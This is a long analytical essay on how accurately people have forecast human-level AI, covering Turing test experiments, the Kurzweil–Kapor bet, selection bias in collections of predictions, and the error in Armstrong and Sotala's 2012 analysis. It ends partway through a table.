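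*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the best test of the forecast so far. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 workers from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. They analyzed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

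They gave two models, Llama and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, two prompts each. The basic prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and added some background facts. The persona prompt also told it to behave like a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang and mostly answers in fewer than five words. For comparison, they included GPT-4o, which is an older model, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

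Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators cannot pick out the person more often than chance. By that standard GPT-4.5 and Llama both passed with the persona. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 percent of games and Llama in 56 percent. Turing's limit is looser, since interrogators may be right 70 percent of the time. Turned around to fit his wording, the results look like this:

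| System | Paid workers identify the human | Students identify the human | Within Turing's 70%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 24% | 31% | Both groups |
| Llama, persona | 35% | 55% | Both groups |
| Llama, basic prompt | 53% | 74% | Paid workers only |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 58% | 72% | Paid workers only |
| ELIZA | 73% | 82% | Neither |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 75% | 83% | Neither |

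ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, came surprisingly close to Turing's limit. Among the paid workers it missed by less than three percentage points, and with only 73 games the margin of error is about ten. Some interrogators chose it as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Meeting the limit is therefore weak evidence of intelligence, at least when interrogators have grown used to polite machines.

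The interrogators also mostly didn't ask the sort of question Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre or tried a standard trick such as telling the model to ignore its instructions, but few did either.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects to scores above 50 percent because, in the test, a machine can be indistinguishable from a person but cannot outdo one. Interrogators who choose the machine as the human 73 percent of the time are telling the two apart but mislabeling them. This is a good reason not to call the machine "indistinguishable" from a person, but it doesn't affect Turing's forecast, which concerns only how often the interrogator is right.

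A stricter experiment gave the opposite result. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) ran the three-player game with GPT-4, following Turing's instructions as closely as they could. Only one participant mistook the model for a person. Participants needed more than five minutes, and Temtsin and colleagues suggest that shorter limits explain the positive results elsewhere. They may well be right, and GPT-4 was also an older model. But Turing's forecast was for a five-minute game, and a longer game is harder for the machine. He made a separate prediction about a harder game in a 1952 BBC radio discussion, where he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred.

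As written, Turing's 1950 forecast missed its date. No machine could do this around 2000, and the first strong experimental evidence that one could came a quarter of a century later. That experiment leaves open whether a machine can withstand a long interrogation by experts, which Turing did not expect before 2052.

### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge gave two time frames in the same paper. In the abstract, he wrote that "within thirty years" people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. He presented the paper at a symposium held on March 30 and 31, 1993, so that period ended in March 2023. In the body, he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that period is still open as of December 2026.

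Boys Who Cried AI marks Vinge on the thirty years, but there are two reasons to mark him on the range instead. First, he offered the range as a clarification, and a writer's own clarification should normally outrank his abstract. Second, the abstract's thirty years applied to having the means to create something, which is not the same as creating it, and a critic cannot show that the means were missing in 2023 just by pointing out that nobody had used them. In the body, however, Vinge also wrote that he believed the creation itself would occur during the next thirty years, and that prediction failed. The fairest entry would record that his best guess was wrong but that the outer limit of his range has not yet passed.

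Even the outer limit is ambiguous. If "surprised" means a 10 percent chance on each side, Vinge gave the period from 2005 to 2030 about an 80 percent chance, but he might have meant 5 or 20 percent on each side. Strictly, he said he would be surprised if the event *occurred* after 2030. That does not cover the possibility that it never occurs, which he takes seriously elsewhere in the paper. Most readers will still count the prediction as a miss if the event has not occurred by 2030, and that seems reasonable.

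The event itself is harder to define. Vinge counted networks of people and computers among the possible superhuman intelligences, but he also thought that in 1993 someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get a perfect score on any written intelligence test. A perfect score by such a team therefore can't be the criterion, and he offered no other criterion.

### The bet on 2029

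Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 is a rare case in which two people who disagreed wrote out the missing details. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet him that it would not happen. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet through its Long Bets project. Wired reported at the time that the project would keep the terms of each wager public and follow it for decades if necessary. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives the stake as $20,000.

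Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules:

- The deadline is the end of 2029, which settles what "by 2029" means.
- A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and together they choose a third member. If they cannot agree, the foundation does.
- The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know.
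- Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all.
- To pass, the computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two foils.

Two hours is 24 times the five-minute limit in Jones and Bergen's games, and their interrogators also had to split that time between two conversations. A result like theirs therefore cannot win the bet.

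The rules still have gaps. They define a human as someone who has not used a machine, even an external computer, to enhance their intelligence. Kurzweil and Kapor presumably wanted to stop judges and foils from getting help, but taken literally, the definition could exclude anyone who relies on a chatbot.

A more serious gap concerns the number of trials. A session has at least three, and the rules don't say whether the computer must pass one of them, most of them or all. Suppose the computer is a perfect imitation, so that the judges can only rank the candidates at random, and each judge names the lowest-ranked one as the machine. Working through the possible rankings, the computer passes a given trial with probability 9/16, or about 56 percent. (The ranking decides everything here, because a computer that two judges place last cannot pass it.) Over three independent trials, the chances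 are:

- at least one pass: 1 − (7/16)³, or about 92 percent
- at least two passes: about 59 percent
- three passes: (9/16)³, or about 18 percent

A flawless machine would almost certainly win under the most lenient reading and probably lose under the strictest. The rules leave the detailed procedures to the committee, so it can fill this gap, but it should do so before anyone knows the trial results.

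Kurzweil has not claimed that his prediction came true early. In 2014 the organizers of a Turing test event announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed by fooling a third of the judges. Kurzweil tried the chatbot, found it poor and posted the transcript. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?*, he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success. In May 2026, La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* reported that he still gave 2029 as the date and thought it might prove conservative.

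The bet remains open. In September 2025, the 524 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) together gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning. Their forecast is not evidence that he has already won.

### Has human-level AI already arrived?

Marking predictions of human-level AI also requires knowing whether it exists yet, and in 2026 informed people disagree about that. In February the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in a comment in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence by any reasonable standard. They argued that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike way of working or superhuman ability, because people are generally intelligent and no individual person has all of these. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied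 that statistical approximation of human answers is not general intelligence.

This dispute is partly about what the machines can do, which more tests can help settle, and partly about whether the right behavior is enough. Armstrong and Sotala met the same difficulty with the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's argument that running a program is not sufficient for understanding. Some versions of the argument would be unaffected even if a machine behaved exactly like a person, so no observation can count against them. But most old predictions were about what machines would do, such as play chess, hold a conversation or do a man's job. Chen and colleagues are right to mark those by performance, whatever the truth about understanding, though how much performance to require is a separate question.

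AI companies don't all use the same standard either. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for "Exceptional AGI", a system at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. In April 2025 they treated it as not yet achieved and considered it plausible by 2030. Hardly any human would meet this standard, since someone in the top 1 percent of skilled lawyers is unlikely to be in the top 1 percent of skilled chemists too. A machine could therefore be human-level in the ordinary sense and still fall well short of it.

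AI researchers have long complained that critics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil's 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today* quotes Kurzweil in 1991 saying that each area of AI "ceases to be considered AI" once people have mastered it. The complaint is fair, but people can also lower the standard when they want to announce a success. Writing the definition down beforehand guards against both changes.

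Forecasting sites do this by giving each version of the milestone its own question. In September 2025, half a year after Jones and Bergen reported an AI's success in five-minute conversations, Metaculus still had several of these questions open. One was on Kurzweil's bet. Another was when an AI would pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, and the central forecast was April 2029. A third was whether machines would reach parity with human intelligence before 2040, and forecasters gave that a 96 percent probability.

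The verdict on an old statement can depend on the definition chosen. In the 1958 lecture, besides his 20-year prediction, Good said that someone would more likely than not develop a really useful artificial brain within 100 years. That prediction is due in December 2058, and lists of failed forecasts leave it out.

| What counts as the "artificial brain" | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A machine that meets Turing's 70% limit in a five-minute conversation | Came true by 2025 |
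| Shah and colleagues' Exceptional AGI | Disputed; depends on which tasks make up a "wide range" |
| A machine that can take over all the problems of science and technology, so that people no longer need to work | Has not happened; open until 2058 |

The last definition is closest to what Good had in mind. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near the "critical size" at which it could design a better one, and he expected only a "very short transition period" before excellent machines were plentiful. If today's systems count as useful in his sense, the intelligence explosion should follow soon. In November 2026, jefftk reread Good and treated the explosion as still ahead, citing an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that it would start in 2027. Good didn't say how long "very short" was, so we can't tell whether a gap of a few years would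 fit his prediction.

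## How selection shapes the record

Even if someone traced every surviving prediction to its source and marked each one fairly, the results could still misrepresent how well people forecast AI, because of selection bias. For a prediction to reach us, somebody had to hold the view, state it in public and get it printed. Then later writers had to repeat it, and a collector had to notice it and decide to keep it, often after learning how it turned out. Some views get through these steps more easily than others, so the surviving predictions are not a random sample of what people believed. Most, but not all, of the steps favor early dates.

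### Who expects AI soon, and who says so

People who think a problem will be solved soon are more likely to spend a career on it, so a field's experts may lean toward optimism before any of them speaks in public. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that optimists enter AI and the most optimistic of them go to work on AGI. This fits the predictions in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a trimmed version of the database that Armstrong and Sotala used. For each prediction, AI Impacts worked out the earliest year by which the speaker seemed to think human-level AI would more likely than not exist. Among statements made since 2000, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, and 2101 for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists, though the last group had only six people.

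AGI researchers may also name earlier dates because they know more. AI Impacts can't rule that out, and treats the gap of about two decades as a rough upper limit on the effect of selection. The gap matters more because AGI researchers, a small specialty, are overrepresented in the record, with 13 of the 41 statements since 2000.

Even among people with the same job, those who expect AI soon have more reason to talk about it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several causes. People seldom write a book to repeat what everyone already thinks, which favors very early or very late dates. People also worry more about a machine due in ten years than one due in a hundred. And often only the early date sounds like a prediction. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before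 2050 mention it. The other five leave it out because they don't expect it to exist by then, so they aren't recorded as predicting anything. All the recorded predictions are then earlier than 2050, even though 2050 is the median of the ten opinions.

Embarrassment can also keep predictions out of the record. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, in part because they had learned from the failed optimism of the 1960s. The database has only three individual predictions published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolate computing power. A researcher who expected AI by 2000 had good reason not to say so in 1978. If willingness to publish predictions changes this much, a graph of published dates by decade partly reflects when it was respectable to publish one.

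### The quiet side of the early record

Muehlhauser reports that the vast majority of early AI papers name no date for human-level AI. He suggests that skeptics may have had less motive to write about it. This is partly a guess, since he found only one clearly cautious AI scientist from the early period. In a 1972 survey, however, 42 percent of the computer scientists who answered put human-level systems more than fifty years away, which gives his suggestion some support.

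The psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider made numerical predictions, but critics could use hardly any of them. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and asked what would happen before then. He cited a study group on the Air Force's problems, which estimated that it would be 1980 before machines could do much militarily significant thinking by themselves. That left perhaps five years to develop a close partnership between people and computers, and 15 years to use it. But he added, "The 15 may be 10 or 500." Counting from 1960, machines alone would replace the partnership sometime between 1975 and 2465.

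Someone compiling a list of failed predictions could quote the study group's date of 1980, but not Licklider's own range, which does not end for more than four centuries. They would also have no reason to include his best short-range forecast. He thought it reasonable to envision, in 10 or 15 years, computing centers that many people would share at a distance, connected to one another by wide-band lines. By 1975 the ARPANET, funded by the US Defense Department, linked dozens of computing sites. Licklider also expected the centers to take over the functions of libraries, but that prediction was much too early.

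The cautious scientist Muehlhauser found was Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and took part in the 1956 Dartmouth conference where AI got its start. In a 1961 panel discussion, Shannon said that translation and pattern recognition might require a new type of computer that might be very hard to invent. Two years later he wrote that machines smart enough to take over were "a long way in the future," if they came at all. On the same 1961 panel, Minsky offered bets on what a properly programmed IBM 704 could eventually do. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, called them nice bets, but asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. Neither Shannon nor Pierce named a date, so counts of dated predictions leave them out, even though Pierce's judgment on this question was better than Minsky's.

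### What gets printed, repeated and found

Journalists like definite statements, optimistic or not. The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950) quotes Howard Aiken, who ran Harvard's Computation Laboratory, saying that computers "can't think any more than a stone." CBS's *The Thinking Machine*, a television program made with MIT, opens with a scientist who won't agree that machines think until one produces something genuinely new. Another scientist confidently expects something close to the robot of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. *"The Thinking Machine" (1960)* (2025) dates the broadcast to October 26, 1960, so his deadline was 1975 at the latest. These cases are too few to measure anything, but they suggest that the press pushes the record toward both extremes and away from people like Licklider.

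Sometimes an article includes doubts that readers later forget. A 1982 *Fortune* article, which Muehlhauser quotes at length, opens with the question of whether AI researchers are on the threshold of a breakthrough, but the rest is about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. In *Life*, Darrach (1970) reported that many computer scientists dismissed talk of autonomous computers as "cybernetic hoopla." Writers have since repeated Minsky's supposed forecast of three to eight years from that article but mostly left out the doubts.

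The same has happened to Shannon. *The Man-Machines*, a chapter of a biography, recounts that in 1984 he proposed bold goals for AI to reach by 2001, including a chess program that was world champion, a computer-written poem in *The New Yorker* and a program that proved the Riemann hypothesis. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, four years ahead of his date. He did not expect a machine to pass the Turing test in his lifetime, and none had when he died in 2001. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* instead features his remark that people will one day be to robots what dogs are to humans. Unlike the 1984 goals, that remark has no date, so it cannot be checked.

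Collectors then work from the predictions that are easy to find. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, repeats AI Impacts' report that as of 2018 there were "around 1,300 public predictions" of when human-level AI would arrive. The popular lists include a few dozen each. Even the database that researchers use most relies heavily on predictions from a few social circles.

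Collectors also tend to record predictions that AI will arrive by a certain date and overlook predictions that it won't. AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor made a bet with each other about 2029, but the database counted it as a prediction only by Kurzweil. In another case, researchers had apparently asked a group whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The database recorded the first answer as a prediction of 70 years and ignored the other two. If the question had said 30 years, the database would have recorded a prediction of 30 years. AI Impacts later tried to correct such entries.

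### A worked example

Several moderate filters in a row can have an extreme effect. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 10 percent of 1,000 researchers expect human-level AI within 20 years. Of these, 30 percent state their forecasts in public, compared with 3 percent of the other researchers. Writers later quote 20 percent of the public short-dated forecasts as failures. They also quote 1 percent of the other public forecasts as failures, perhaps because of a misreading or a mistake on a side issue.

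| Stage | Short-dated | Others | Share short-dated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the view | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| State it in public | 30 | 27 | 53% |
| Quoted later as a failure | 6 | 0.27 | 96% |

Someone who read only the quotations would conclude that nearly all researchers expected AI within 20 years, when nine in ten did not.

The calculation is simpler in odds. Each filter multiplies the odds that a surviving statement is short-dated by the ratio of the two pass rates:

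odds after = odds before × (pass rate for short-dated ÷ pass rate for others)

The odds of a short date start at 1 to 9. The first filter multiplies them by 30/3 = 10 and the second by 20/1 = 20, which brings them to 200 to 9, or about 22 to 1. Several weak filters can also have a large combined effect. Five that each favor short dates by two to one would multiply the odds by 32, raising a 10 percent minority to 78 percent of the record.

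We can't work out how many researchers held a view from its share of the quotations without knowing the pass rates. If 70 percent of researchers had expected AI within 20 years, and all the filters together had favored their view by only ten to one, 96 percent of the quotations would again be predictions of AI within 20 years. So the famous quotations could have come from a field where most researchers were optimists or from one with only a few outspoken optimists.

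### Statements compared with surveys

Comparing surveys with public statements gives a rough measure of one of these filters. A survey asks everyone in a group, including people who would never have volunteered a date. If early dates are more likely to become public, surveys should give later dates than the public statements of similar people. AI Impacts made this comparison for seven surveys, two of which come from interviews that the writer Alexander Kruel held with researchers in 2011 and 2012.

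| Survey | Main participants | Median year in similar people's statements | Median year in survey | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel | AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| Kruel | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09 | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| FHI | AGI researchers and others | 2033–2062 | 2050 | In range |
| Klein | Futurists and others | 2030–2062 | 2050 | In range |
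| AI@50 | AI researchers and others | 2051–2062 | 2056 | In range |
| Bainbridge | Others | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

Where single figures can be compared, the differences range from −2 to +23 years and average just under ten. AI Impacts describes the gap as on the order of a decade here, but as less than a decade on its page about publication biases.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. By its own account, AI Impacts sorted people into groups only roughly. It also counted the Kruel interviews as both surveys and statements, so the two rows comparing surveys with statements partly compare the same people with themselves. Only two other rows show a definite difference, and the larger difference is doubtful because the median of 2062 for "others" does not match the 2101 that the same page gives for that group's statements since 2000. The medians for the other three groups do match.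 Using 2101 would change the Bainbridge difference from +23 years to −16.

The comparison may also understate the bias. If an interviewer asks someone who expects AI by 2020 whether it will exist by 2060, they will say yes, and the database will record 2060, which is later than the date they believe in. Surveys of AGI researchers don't correct for who became an AGI researcher. It is reasonable to believe that public statements run early by some years, but there is little evidence for a correction of exactly ten years.

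### Lists of failures

The last filter applies after the deadline, when the collector already knows how each prediction turned out. Collecting only failures, or only successes, and then counting them is sampling on the outcome. Several lists online in 2026 were openly compiled this way.

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions' *Methodology & scope* sets four conditions for an entry:

- The predictor was a researcher, executive or public intellectual with an identifiable role in AI at the time.
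- The prediction names a specific year or a short window.
- A primary source, or a widely cited secondary one, supports the quotation.
- Either the date has passed and events have falsified the prediction or the predictor has retracted it, or the date is still ahead and the prediction is prominent enough to log now.

The second condition excludes Licklider's range and Shannon's caution. The fourth excludes every prediction that had come true before the Archive began. Its catalogue lets visitors filter entries by only two outcomes, "Closed (falsified)" and "Open," so an open prediction that came true tomorrow would fit neither. Every closed entry would therefore be a failure however accurate the forecasters of the last seventy years had been.

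The length of such a list depends on the counting rule. Keenable lists 44 missed predictions by 30 people when it counts every statement, and 29 when it counts one per person. The headline for the shorter version is that "12 of 29 named forecasters" set deadlines in the last ten years that passed unmet. All 29 missed their deadlines, and the 12 are those who made their predictions since 2016, so 41 percent is their share of the list, not a failure rate. Keenable states that neither version is a complete census, and neither could produce a failure rate, because both include only failed predictions.

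This rule leaves out correct predictions such as David Levy's. Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years. Leading AI researchers expected him to lose, but he won the bet in 1978. Keenable lists him only for later extensions of the bet, which he lost, and warns readers to treat the entry with caution.

Levy's case also casts doubt on Keenable's finding that only two of the 44 statements were too pessimistic about AI. Levy bet against the computer and lost, so he was too pessimistic as well, which makes at least three. The true imbalance between optimistic and pessimistic errors could be much smaller, since a search for missed deadlines will mostly find predictions that were too optimistic. When a machine does something years before a skeptic expected, people call it a breakthrough and seldom look up the skeptic's prediction.

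AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is better designed because it records successes as well as failures. In September 2026 it reported that 1 of 5 settled forecasts had come true. The correct forecast was that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses included Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years.

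The site's 20 percent score can't be taken as the success rate of AI forecasts in general. The site logs what it calls the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be bolder than average. It added the Hinton entry in June 2026, five years after the deadline, when it was already clear that radiologists were still in demand. The other four settled forecasts had 2025 deadlines, so their outcomes were probably also known when the site added them. Six more forecasts are open, and if the three that the site rates as on track come true before any others settle, the score will rise to 4 of 8. The gold medal forecast was also Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Paul Christiano, a fellow AI safety researcher. The site counts Yudkowsky's side as a hit but doesn't count Christiano's as a miss. Even if the five settled forecasts were a random sample, one success in five would be consistent with a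 true rate anywhere from about 1 to 72 percent.

### Claims of "never" and advertised hits

One could just as easily compile the opposite list, of people who said that machines would never do something. It could include Aiken, who also told The Saturday Evening Post that there was no substitute for the mathematician, "and there never will be." Machines now do a good deal of work that only mathematicians could do in 1950. The list could also include the librarian Mortimer Taube. On Muehlhauser's reading, Taube seems to argue in a 1961 book that machine learning is impossible, and then admits that some programs already learn to play games.

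A list of "never" claims has all the problems of the other lists and one more. A claim that something will never happen can be proved wrong but not right, so even in a complete census, all the settled claims would be failures. Levy avoided this problem by limiting his claim to ten years, after which it could be proved right.

Such a list can also be unfair to the people on it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is one of Keenable's two pessimists because of what he said about chess in the 1960s. But Muehlhauser later judged that Dreyfus's 1965 report on AI was largely correct in its criticisms of the methods of the day, and for roughly the right reasons. Anyone who knows Dreyfus only from the chess entry will think he had nothing useful to say.

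Forecasters who advertise only their correct predictions are also selecting on the outcome. Someone who makes 20 predictions, each with a one-in-four chance of coming true, can expect five to be correct, and a list of only those five would make the forecaster look far more accurate than they are. The same can happen by luck across many forecasters. If the 1,300 predictions known in 2018 had been spread evenly over forty years, about 32 would have named each year. Whenever human-level AI arrives, reporters will easily find people who predicted the date correctly, and those people may have had no better method than everyone else.

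The remedy is to publish every forecast. State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, tracks all the forecasts it has made since 2018. Of the 59 graded so far, 53 percent were correct, or 66 percent with partial credit, and another 10 are open for 2026. Its page features the correct forecasts prominently, but readers can also see the total number. The 53 percent still depends on which questions the forecasters chose, since anyone can raise their success rate by making safer predictions.

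### What a list of failures is good for

Compilers of these lists can reasonably argue that people who make confident public predictions should have to answer for them. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions gives its purpose as "neither ridicule nor vindication," and argues that public forecasts shape research funding and policy. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* complains that pundits are rarely held accountable for bold claims that go viral. Both are right that somebody should keep a record of such predictions. A chief executive who raised money on a promise for 2025 should expect to be asked about it in 2026, regardless of how many other people were right.

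A list with accurate entries is also enough to prove that something happened. Simon and Newell's chess forecast, for example, proves that leading AI scientists have made confident predictions that failed. Showing how often predictions fail takes more evidence. Keenable's six entries for Elon Musk are good evidence that he has repeatedly set deadlines and missed them, but nobody can calculate his hit rate from a list that leaves out correct predictions.

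A better argument for studying loud predictions is that most readers get today's forecasts from the press and from company leaders, so they need to know how often loud forecasts fail more than what quiet researchers privately think. In the worked example, if AI fails to arrive within the 20 years, 10 percent of all the researchers were wrong, compared with 53 percent of those who spoke in public, and the second figure is the relevant one for newspaper readers. To find the real failure rate of loud predictions, a collector would have to record them as people make them and keep the ones that come true as well as the ones that fail.

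## The collection of 95 predictions and the error in its analysis

The Singularity Institute, a research group now called MIRI, paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature since 1950 for AI predictions. Theirs is the best-known attempt to collect such predictions regardless of how they turned out. They found 257, of which 95 gave a timeline. Kaj Sotala sorted the predictions into categories, and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute reduced each timeline to a single year. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala published an analysis whose most striking conclusion was that AI experts' dates look just like everybody else's. That conclusion came from misreading a spreadsheet column, and it stood until 2016.

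### Turning each prediction into a year

The 95 statements came in many forms, and someone had to make them comparable. Armstrong, in *AI timeline prediction data*, gives the rules he used:

- For a range, take the midpoint, rounded down.
- For a year with a 50 percent chance attached, take that year.
- For a collection of expert opinions, take the median expert's.
- If the person predicted something less or more than human-level AI and gave no other date, take that date as it stands. Armstrong found about as many predictions of one kind as of the other, and not many of either.
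- For phrases such as "within thirty years" or "during this century," read extracts from the source and decide whether the person meant a range or an end date.

The last rule leaves the most room for judgment. Vinge's "within thirty years," written in 1993, becomes 2023 if read as an end date, or 2008 if read as a range and reduced to its midpoint. AI Impacts gives a more extreme example. Someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" and someone who expects it "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same, but these rules could put them 50 years apart. The rules also leave out confidence, since Kurzweil's "will" and Good's "more probable than not" each become a single year.

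Armstrong knew that some of these choices were his own judgments. He released one copy of the data with his estimates and one without, and asked other people to set their rules before working from the copy without them. The data include his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207. He counted it as a non-expert's prediction and said he no longer stood by it.

### What the paper reported

With one year per prediction, Armstrong and Sotala could subtract the year of writing to get each prediction's horizon, the number of years ahead it placed human-level AI. Of the 62 predictions they labeled expert, 21 (34 percent) had horizons of 16 to 25 years, as did 13 (39 percent) of the 33 they labeled non-expert. Graphs of the two groups' horizons were almost identical, which suggested to them that experts and amateurs choose dates through similar psychological processes. The graph for the 15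 predictions that had already failed looked much the same. Gaps of fifty years between predicted dates were common, and seven dates were after 2100.

None of this surprised them, because they had started from research on when experts judge well. According to a table by the psychologist James Shanteau, experts do well when a task repeats, when they can break the problem into parts and, above all, when they soon learn whether they were right. Human-level AI has never existed, and someone who predicts the year it will arrive usually gets no feedback. The only condition in the table that AI forecasting clearly met was that people expect some errors.

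*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the finding about experts. It reported a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, leaving out dates after 2100. But two groups' predictions can be equally spread around different years, so similar spreads don't show equal skill. Nobody could compare the groups' accuracy either, because no prediction of human-level AI had yet come true. The 2012 paper acknowledged that experts might still be more accurate.

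### The misread column

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the two groups were not experts and non-experts at all. Katja Grace of AI Impacts had used the same data for other work. She argued as follows:

1. The spreadsheet that Armstrong and Sotala published has no column for whether a person is an expert.
2. It does have eight columns for how the person arrived at the prediction. They include "causal model," "outside view" (reasoning from similar cases), "philosophical argument" and "expert authority."
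3. The "expert authority" label applies to 62 predictions, which leaves 33. Those are exactly the sizes of the paper's two groups.
4. Sotala, who did the coding, thought this must be what had happened.

Judging by the comments in the data, "expert authority" covers both experts who offer a date on intuition alone and outsiders who rely on what experts think. AI researchers who backed a date with a calculation, such as Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, were therefore counted as non-experts. Brad Darrach, the *Life* reporter who wrote about Shakey, was counted as an expert. Five people (Good, Moravec, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber and the roboticist Rodney Brooks) were in both groups, because the spreadsheet recorded them giving a bare opinion on one occasion and something else on another. This overlap accounts for a little over a tenth of the data.

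Mixing two groups shrinks any real difference between them. If a share *m* of each group really belongs in the other, then

observed gap between the averages = (1 − 2*m*) × true gap

Grace noticed about ten obviously doubtful labels among the 95 without checking systematically. If *m* is 0.1, 80 percent of a true gap would still show, but if a careful check raised the estimate to 0.3, only 40 percent would. The groups were also small. Even with perfect labels, shares of 34 percent in a group of 62 and 39 percent in a group of 33 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 15 points higher in the larger group to about 25 points higher in the smaller one.

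Armstrong and Sotala had actually compared, roughly, predictions based on expert intuition with predictions based on something else. The two groups had similar horizons, which didn't surprise Grace. Kurzweil, for example, gives nearly the same date whether or not he mentions hardware.

Sotala accepted the correction in a post with the same title as Grace's, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. A misunderstanding about what his coding of the data meant had led to a false conclusion in the paper. He was embarrassed by the mistake but proud that he and Armstrong had shared the data, which had allowed Grace to find the error.

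Armstrong supplied a new count, using AI Impacts' edited data and its four groups of people:

| Group | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

These percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so the 13 percent for "others" is one prediction. Even the gap between AGI researchers (7 of 13) and other AI researchers (6 of 22) could be due to chance. If the two groups did not differ, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still appear about one time in nine. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse." Still, the pattern conflicts with the published finding, because people outside the field expect AI latest.

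### Which conclusions survive

The error invalidates the claim, made in both the 2012 and 2014 papers, that experts' dates match those of non-experts. It doesn't establish the opposite, because Grace had no time to classify every predictor and repeat the analysis. Even if the two groups' dates did differ, that would not show which group was right. Similar dates would not have shown that experts lack skill either, because non-experts may borrow experts' dates. In a November 2012 online discussion of Armstrong and Sotala, one participant recalled seeing many non-experts in the data do this.

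Sotala argued that three things still supported the broader conclusion that AI experts are bad at predicting when AI will arrive: experts disagree widely, many past predictions have failed, and psychology gives reasons to expect little skill at such a task. The error affects the psychological argument least, because that argument never relied on the spreadsheet. But the argument gives only a general reason to expect poor forecasts, and nobody has measured how poor these forecasts are.

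The argument from disagreement is sound in its simplest form, since two experts who write in the same year and name dates fifty years apart cannot both be nearly right. But the 26-year spread exaggerates the disagreement, because it combines predictions made over six decades. If everyone from 1950 to 2012 had said "20 years from now," with the same number of predictions each year, the predicted dates would have had a standard deviation of 62/√12, or about 18 years, without any disagreement. The effect in the actual collection is smaller, because most of the predictions come from the end of the period.

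The failed predictions are the weakest support, for a reason that has nothing to do with the misread column.

### Predictions that could not have failed yet

No human-level AI existed in 2012, so a prediction had failed if its date had passed, whether the reasoning behind it was good or bad. For the 2012 paper, then, a failed prediction was any prediction for which

year made + horizon ≤ 2012

By 2012, a prediction made in 1960 could have failed if its horizon was 52 years or less, but one made in 2000 only if its horizon was 12 years or less. Predictions with later dates could not yet be checked, and statisticians call them censored.

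Censoring can create differences where none exist. Suppose that three people made predictions in each of the years 1960, 1980 and 2000, and that one of them always said 10 years, one 30 years and one 60 years. Opinion stays exactly the same throughout. In 2012 the record looks like this:

| Year made | 10 years ahead | 30 years ahead | 60 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
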